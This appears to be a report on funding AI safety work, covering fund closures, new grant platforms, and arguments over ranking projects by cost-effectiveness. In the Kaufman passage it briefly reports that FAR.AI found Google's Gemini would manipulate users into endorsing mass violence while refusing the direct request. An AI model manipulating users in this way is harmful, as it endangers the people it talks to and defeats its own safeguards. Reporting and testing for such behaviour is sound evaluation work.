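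There was also a legal reason. The fund belonged to the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity, and some of the grants that most excited Parikh were awkward for it, including grants to individuals, to for-profit companies and for work close to political advocacy. Parikh had begun to limit which grants to consider because some could cause the charity trouble.

Parikh decided against passing the fund's name to a new team because the fund's record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people, and a new team should earn its own reputation. Even a sound evaluation of a fund can therefore lose its value when a few people leave, and in AI safety they may leave before anyone can tell whether their grants worked.

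### The Transformative AI Fund

EA Funds launched the Transformative AI Fund in August 2026 under Lowe Lundin, who had run AI grantmaking at the Astralis Foundation. It supports new projects in AI safety and governance, usually with grants of less than $150,000, and pays for work on pandemics or nuclear weapons only where AI is involved. The team expects most grants to achieve little and a few to achieve a great deal. The fund started with about $1 million from the Long-Term Future Fund.

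Giving What We Can's *Effective Altruism Funds* says the 2023 recommendation does not carry over because the new fund has different managers and a somewhat different purpose. Giving What We Can regards the old managers' decision to hand over $1 million as a positive sign, but it is a modest one because Parikh also advises the new fund. Some of the money donors gave to a recommended fund has nonetheless ended up in one that nobody has reviewed.

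The new fund may be easier to check than the old one. EA Funds has promised quarterly reports, starting before the end of 2026, with statistics and selected write-ups explaining what it funded and why. Giving What We Can will most likely review the fund in early 2027, when it will be only about half a year old. Reviewers will have applications, decisions and written reasons to examine, but hardly any results. If a few big successes have to justify the whole portfolio, such an early review can provide very little evidence of whether the fund picks them well.

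### Lightcone Commons

The Long-Term Future Fund's managers kept control of up to three-quarters of its remaining balance and planned to distribute most of it through Lightcone Commons. Oliver Habryka, one of those managers and the head of Lightcone Infrastructure, launched this platform in 2026. The platform uses a version of the S-Process open to many funders. Habryka expected the first round to distribute $15 million to $25 million, including about $2 million from the Long-Term Future Fund. Other expected participants included Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz.

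Funders can rank projects themselves, or rank evaluators and let the evaluators choose. When two funders want to support the same project, they share the cost in proportion to their total budgets. Suppose a funder with $6 million would give a project up to $100,000, and a funder with $2 million would give it up to $150,000. They split the first $100,000 three to one, so the larger funder pays $75,000 and the smaller pays $25,000. The smaller funder then pays the remaining $50,000 alone. Because the rule is fixed, neither funder has much reason to hold back in the hope that the other will pay for everything.

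Funders on the platform have to decide for themselves which evaluators to trust. Habryka advises those who do not already trust one to spend about ten hours reading evaluations and watching debates before choosing whom to follow. Funders can see almost all the evaluations before committing any money, but small donors cannot, because Habryka wants participants who are reasonably likely to give at least $50,000 in a round. Evaluators may share their reasoning with other participants but do not have to publish it.

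The platform also tries to ease the pressure on evaluators' time. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, writes that recommenders in that year's Survival and Flourishing Fund round were supposed to spend 30 hours on more than 200 applications, or about nine minutes each before subtracting time for meetings. Mowshowitz regularly spent more than 30 hours and still felt "starved for time". As an evaluator for Lightcone Commons, he planned to ignore most applications outside his main interests. This should make his assessments more careful, but a project that interests none of the evaluators may get only an initial screening. Evaluators also receive 2% of the money they direct, which pays them for their work but rewards them for attracting funders as well as for being right. Lightcone waived its fees on the Long-Term Future Fund's contribution. The first round's recommendations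 were due around October 22.

### Donations in the meantime

With both its recommended funds closing, Giving What We Can approached eight possible replacements in 2026. Only Longview's Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund was available and ready for review, according to Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026). That fund supports war games, policy advice and fellowships meant to reduce the risk of nuclear war. It deals with AI mainly as something that could complicate decisions in a crisis, so even a favorable review would not give AI safety donors a new option. Giving What We Can aimed to have a result by December but had published none in the first days of that month, and its page on the fund, *Longview Philanthropy*, still described it as unevaluated.

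Gifts that reached the Risks and Resilience Fund before October 2026 go to the two closing funds for their final rounds. Giving What We Can will allocate later gifts based on the new reviews. If the nuclear fund passes, it will probably get a share, but Giving What We Can does not expect to give it everything, because donors differ about which risks matter most. The rest will wait until a larger set of reviews finishes in early 2027, and regular quarterly grants should resume in the second quarter. Giving What We Can considers this better than making a less informed choice sooner, although it delays funding by several months in a fast-moving field.

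Donors who do not want to wait can use the same website to give to the Transformative AI Fund or Founders Pledge's Global Catastrophic Risks Fund, but Giving What We Can has not reviewed or recommended either.

If no fund passes in 2027, Giving What We Can expects its own researchers to choose projects, with advice from various experts, until they find an evaluator they can rely on. The researchers would then be making judgements they have so far left to specialists, in a field where they described their own expertise as limited.

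## Proposals for an evaluator and doubts that the work can be ranked

If Giving What We Can's researchers end up choosing AI safety projects themselves, they will need a way to tell which projects are better. Several people who know the field doubt that anyone can do this reliably. Their objections would apply even to an evaluator with plenty of staff, money and small donors.

### Outcomes nobody can observe

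Nobody can count the catastrophes an AI safety group prevented the way researchers can count child deaths in places with and without bed nets. In Eevee's 2023 thread, the commenter CEvans argued that this makes it essentially impossible to be objective about how much a charity has reduced the risk. An evaluator could only look at people's track records and the quality of their reasoning, which is roughly what grantmakers already do when they ask donors to trust them.

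Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting pandemics early, replied that projects have earlier steps that people can check. His group cannot observe a pandemic it prevented, but it can test whether its methods pick out known viruses in genetic data without being given their sequences. Some AI safety work also produces results that people can check. The research nonprofit FAR.AI found that Google's Gemini would manipulate users into endorsing mass violence, although it refused the same request when asked directly. According to Founders Pledge, which granted FAR.AI $500,000 for further evaluations, Google then built its own tests for manipulation and cut Gemini's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points.

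CEvans conceded that the original claim was too strong, but pointed out that donors must make many guesses to get from such a result to what they care about. In Kaufman's case, a donor would still have to know how likely the next catastrophic pandemic is to come from a known pathogen, and how much an early warning would help. To value the Gemini result, a donor would have to know how much manipulation by AI adds to the risk of catastrophe, and whether Google would have found the problem anyway. Intermediate results are therefore most useful for comparing groups that do the same kind of work, and much less useful to a donor deciding whether to fund model testing or lobbying for a law.

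### Invented inputs

That choice requires a common unit. In the same thread, Thomas Larsen used the microdoom, a one-in-a-million reduction in the probability of existential catastrophe, and worked through two examples, calling them "terrible estimates".

One was a campaign for a law to regulate the training of the most powerful AI systems. Larsen gave the law a 4% chance of passing and guessed that it would lower the probability of catastrophe by one percentage point. The campaign is then worth

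0.04 × 0.01 = 0.0004, or 400 microdooms.

The other was a year of research by an average participant in MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers. Larsen assumed that 3,000 person-years of work had so far solved 1% of the alignment problem (how to build a superintelligent AI that pursues the goals people would endorse on reflection). Larsen also assumed that solving all of it would provide half of what is necessary to avoid catastrophe. A year of research is then worth

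0.5 × 0.01 ÷ 3,000 ≈ 0.0000017, or 1.7 microdooms.

The campaign looks about 240 times as good as the researcher, but the comparison leaves out cost. If the campaign costs $10 million and the researcher costs $100,000, a million dollars buys 40 microdooms from the campaign and 17 from research, so the campaign is only 2.4 times as good per dollar. Larsen first estimated past research at 1,000 person-years, then tripled the figure because it seemed low. With the original figure, a million dollars buys 50 microdooms from research, which puts research ahead of the campaign.

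Larsen also noted that the law might backfire, for instance if it created a licensing body that the industry soon captured, and might raise the risk by 5 points. If q is the probability that the law, once passed, backfires in this way, its expected benefit in percentage points is

(1 − q) × 1 − q × 5 = 1 − 6q,

which turns negative once q is more than one-sixth. At a 10% chance of backfiring, the campaign is worth 160 microdooms. At 20%, it is worth minus 80. Two reviewers who differ by only 10 percentage points on a question that nobody can settle with data would disagree about whether to support the campaign or oppose it.

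Michael Dickens described this problem in Trazzi's 2025 thread, saying that the estimator has to make up numbers, that readers will disagree widely about them, and that changing them radically changes the result. CEvans added that some inputs are hard even to interpret, such as the claim that alignment is half of what is necessary, and thought a final figure would mislead donors who do not know the field well.

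Dickens and Larsen both still want more estimates. Larsen believed that ten hours' work on each example could greatly narrow the uncertainty, but CEvans doubted it. A better argument for rough numbers is that other people can correct them, which they couldn't do with a review that merely called a project promising. For example, Dickens had recently published a back-of-the-envelope comparison of ordinary animal advocacy with AnimalHarmBench, a test of how AI models treat animal welfare. When he mentioned it in the thread, Artūrs Kaņepājs replied that the test had cost about a tenth of the figure used in the comparison.

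### Disputed assumptions and possible harm

Fact-checking would not settle some disagreements. Claire Zabel's list in the 2025 thread included population ethics (how to value lives that may never exist) and the number of beings who will live in the far future. Ozzie Gooen wrote in 2023 that opinions about AI projects in particular seemed intuitive and somewhat arbitrary, because people disagree about so many of the key considerations.

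They can even disagree about whether a project's success would be good. When Open Philanthropy paid to found the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank, it worried that the center might do harm by drawing the government into regulating AI too early. In Larsen's example, regulation is the benefit. Timing may explain part of the difference, since AI advanced a lot between the two judgements, but an evaluator that published one ranking would have had to decide each time whether regulation would be good.

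Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, thought any evaluator that ignored these disagreements was "pretty doomed". Nanda suggested stating a set of assumptions and estimating what an extra million dollars would do if those assumptions were true. The commenter tylermjohn had proposed something similar in 2023, with separate models for donors who differ in their values and their views of extinction risk.

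For Larsen's law, this would mean publishing one figure for readers who think it has a 5% chance of backfiring (280 microdooms) and another for those who think the chance is 25% (minus 200). Readers could then see that they disagree about regulation, not about the campaigners' competence. But three disputed questions with two answers each would require eight sets of results, so Nanda suggested grouping common worldviews. The evaluator would still have to invent many of the inputs within each worldview.

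Eevee suggested avoiding the problem by rating only things like research quality and workplace culture, and letting donors decide which problems matter. Jason, who had set out the four conditions for useful evaluation, doubted that many subfields agree on what good research is.

### Two attempts that stopped short of a ranking

Nuño Sempere had tried to quantify the impact of longtermist organizations two years before that discussion. *Shallow evaluations of longtermist organizations* (Sempere, 2021) lists the questions someone would have to answer to make such an estimate for each group and gives tentative answers. Sempere had hoped to produce a ranking like GiveWell's, though with far wider ranges, but could not settle enough of the questions or convert the answers to a common unit. One candidate unit was the "microtopia", a millionth of the value of an ideal long-term future.

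The most informative entry covered the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, which studies how to produce food after a catastrophe such as nuclear war. The group's own model gave a 95% probability that an extra dollar for its field did more good than one for AI safety. Sempere changed the inputs that seemed wrong and got about 50%. The entry on Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk was much weaker. Sempere skimmed its researchers' past work and classified about 14 of 23 as unproductive or not aligned with longtermist priorities, which commenters called "almost unfairly subjective". Sempere also warned readers about errors in earlier evaluations, including significant mistakes on 2 of 24 grants in one and on at least 3 of 10 forum posts in another.

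In May 2025, Lydia Nottingham spent about 20 hours trying to evaluate AI safety nonprofits for Manifund. There were more than 50, so Nottingham narrowed the search to those working on techniques to make superintelligent systems safe, rather than on tests and rules for deciding when a system may be released. That left 13 organizations, six of which were publicly seeking donations. The six ranged from the Center for AI Safety to small research groups such as Orthogonal and Luthien. Nottingham was still unsure how to rank them at the end, and wanted to know why Open Philanthropy had funded Timaeus, a similar group, but none of the six. An outsider could not tell whether they had been turned down or had never applied. Nottingham expected that 100 hours of work would have led to quite different conclusions.

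### The study of YouTube channels

Four months later, Manifund published a much narrower study that did produce a ranking. Abramovitch and Chen (2025) called the study, *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, early work on a "GiveWell for AI Safety". Marcus Abramovitch, a trader who also makes grants through Manifund, did most of the analysis. He started with video because viewing figures are easy to get and anyone can watch the videos, whereas much policy work is done in private.

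The study's unit is the quality-adjusted viewer minute:

views × video length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm.

- Qa is the quality of the audience. A person picked at random from the whole world counts as 1, and most audiences score between 1 and 10. An audience made up solely of the US president might score a billion.
- Qf is how well the video conveys an important message, compared with an average video by Robert Miles, a long-established AI safety YouTuber. If Abramovitch would trade two minutes of a video for one of Miles's, it scores 0.5.
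- Qm runs from −1 to 1 and measures how far the message matches the one the evaluator most wants to spread.

Suppose a 12-minute video gets 100,000 views and people watch a third of it on average. That makes 400,000 viewer minutes. With an audience score of 4, a fidelity score of 0.5 and a perfectly matched message, the total is 800,000 quality-adjusted minutes. If the video cost $5,000, that is 160 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar.

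Abramovitch wrote a script to collect views and video lengths from YouTube and assumed that people watched 33% of each video, unless the creator sent actual figures. Costs included a market salary for unpaid work and were hard to estimate from outside. Public grants suggested that the channel Rational Animations had spent about $3.5 million, but its staff told Abramovitch the figure was nearly $4.4 million.

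He found that good channels produced roughly 150 to 300 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar. AI Species and Cognitive Revolution, which both earn money from their content, did best, along with well-produced videos of 5 to 30 minutes. By comparison, paying people the average global income to watch would yield 10 minutes per dollar, while promoting existing videos on YouTube or running a Super Bowl advertisement would each yield about 8. The Super Bowl figure rises to 24 if it is tripled to account for the game's mostly American audience.

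The comparison favors the channels because their scores include quality weights, while the figures for paid viewers and YouTube promotion do not. Before weighting, the estimate for Miles was 31.6 million viewer minutes for $1 million, or about 32 per dollar. That is four times as good as YouTube promotion, compared with twenty or more times as good after weighting. However, the advertising figures leave out the cost of making the content. The study also subtracts a channel's income from its costs. Cognitive Revolution cost about $750,000 and earned $500,000, so the subtraction triples its score. Abramovitch acknowledged that this strained the formula, and that he was measuring average rather than marginal cost-effectiveness.

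Several readers questioned the use of viewer minutes as the unit. Kaufman would rather have 100 million people watch a two-minute introduction than 4 million watch an hour-long one, though the second produces more viewer minutes. Abramovitch was unsure about that case but thought the value of extra minutes fell only slowly, since people rarely act on a one-minute clip. Trazzi's TikTok clips came first by a wide margin when Dickens ranked the channels by views per dollar, but fifth when he combined views and minutes using a geometric mean.

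Another commenter, lilly, said that counting viewer minutes is like counting the bed nets distributed, when donors want to know how many malaria cases the nets prevented. Other measures come closer to the effects donors care about. The channel Siliconversations made a video urging people to email their political representatives, and about 80,000 views led to some 2,000 emails. According to Trazzi, a video that a much larger channel made with the same campaign group led to fewer emails. The Existential Risk Observatory surveyed people exposed to its media work and reported that 22% on average had lastingly changed their minds about whether AI is an existential risk.

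### What the creators disputed

Trazzi, who had asked for an AI safety GiveWell a week earlier, objected to his own score. The study gave his TikTok clips 18 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar, and he calculated 389. The difference has two parts:

- **Viewing time.** Trazzi said the study's figure was too low by an order of magnitude. This is a factual question that his account data can settle, and it explains a factor of about seven.
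- **Cost.** The study used $24,000. Trazzi counted $8,000, for the four weeks he had worked on a Manifund grant. Abramovitch replied that the right figure was $26,000, because Trazzi had been posting for 13 weeks and valued his time at $2,000 a week. Nobody disputed how much money had changed hands. They disagreed about whether unpaid work counts as a cost.

Abramovitch had a good reason to count creators' unpaid work. Otherwise, creators could improve their scores by not paying themselves for a while, and a donor who then funded them at a normal salary would get much less per dollar than the score implied. With Trazzi's viewing time and Abramovitch's cost, the clips score about 120, far above the published figure but below the range for good channels.

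Abramovitch and Trazzi also disagreed about the quality weights, which were mostly a matter of judgement. Abramovitch gave the clips a combined weight of 0.1, partly because he thought short excerpts from other people's interviews conveyed the message poorly. Trazzi proposed 1, which would raise the score by another factor of ten. Some of his evidence was factual, such as his viewers' ages and countries, but how much more a viewer in a rich country matters is a value judgement. After Nanda challenged his fidelity score, Trazzi checked the scale Abramovitch had used for others and halved the score.

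Miles found larger errors. He had received about $300,000 in grants, not the $1 million the study counted, and the study had left out his popular videos for another channel, Computerphile. He calculated that it had understated his cost-effectiveness by a factor of 12.5 to 14.8. Chen explained that the $1 million was meant to include unpaid time, so part of this gap has the same cause as the dispute with Trazzi. Leaving out the Computerphile viewing time was simply an error, and it accounts for a factor of about four.

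These corrections appeared within days because the data and formula were public. The scores moved this much even though YouTube videos have unusually good data, so scores for policy or research would be far less stable. Abramovitch planned to extend the method to books and podcasts, and eventually to training programs, lobbying and research. Together, he and Chen were spending about a quarter of one full-time job on it. In April 2026, Chen said Manifund had no more such studies in progress.

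### grantmaking.ai

Chen pointed instead to grantmaking.ai, a new platform that he advises. In *We're building grantmaking.ai*, Brooks (2026) describes it as a cross between GiveWell and Crunchbase, a database of companies and their investors. The platform's staff build a profile of each AI safety organization, project or independent researcher from public sources, and the people concerned can then add how much money they have left and how much they need. Reviewers publish their top picks with explanations, and other users can endorse or comment on them. Brooks wants a new donor with $500,000 to be able to find 15 projects that several trusted people recommend and that still need money.

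An older site, the GiveWiki, had tried to combine donors' opinions automatically by giving more weight to donors with better track records. *The GiveWiki's top picks in AI safety for the giving season* acknowledged that only 36 people had imported their donation histories, and that the rest of its data favored well-known organizations. To attract participants, the founders of grantmaking.ai opened a $1 million grant round in June 2026, funded by the donor Anton Makiievskyi, with grants of $5,000 to $50,000. Brooks (2026), in *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai*, named three reviewers: Abramovitch, Gavin Leech of the research firm Arb, and Ryan Kidd, who runs MATS. The founders also set aside $100,000 for the best commenters to grant to projects of their choice.

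Decisions were due by July 28. Manifund's *grantmaking.ai* gives the terms of the round but doesn't list the winners. Recipients have to post public updates every quarter, so outsiders should eventually be able to compare the reviewers' picks with what the projects achieved, which few evaluators in this field have made possible.

When a commenter asked about the downsides, Brooks conceded that poor reviews could direct money to harmful projects, that public criticism could hurt people, and that applicants might game the system or turn it into a popularity contest. Brooks thought these problems were manageable, but had not yet decided how to handle negative comments. If the platform hides them, donors will have the same problem they have with Larks and Mowshowitz, who mostly left bad work unmentioned. Another commenter, Ethan Cole, worried that reviewers would follow the first few comments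 or familiar names, and suggested collecting their opinions privately before any discussion. The team had considered hiding reviewers' scores from one another but decided against it for the first round.

Brooks argues that the field's biggest bottleneck is grantmaker capacity, not money, and hopes that people who write good public reviews will go on to become grantmakers. Caleb Parikh, announcing the closure of the Long-Term Future Fund, doubted that evaluators' hours were the main constraint on spending billions of dollars well. Parikh put more weight on the field's ability to notice and act on important considerations that others underrate. A commenter called Mckiev, apparently Makiievskyi, wrote during the grant round that there seemed to be too much funding and too few great applicants.

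Brooks and Parikh are partly discussing different funding. Small grants do take many hours per dollar, and a shared database would save some of those hours because funders wouldn't each have to collect the same facts. It would do less for the problem Parikh described. If reviewers read one another's opinions before forming their own, they may also be less likely to notice what the others missed.
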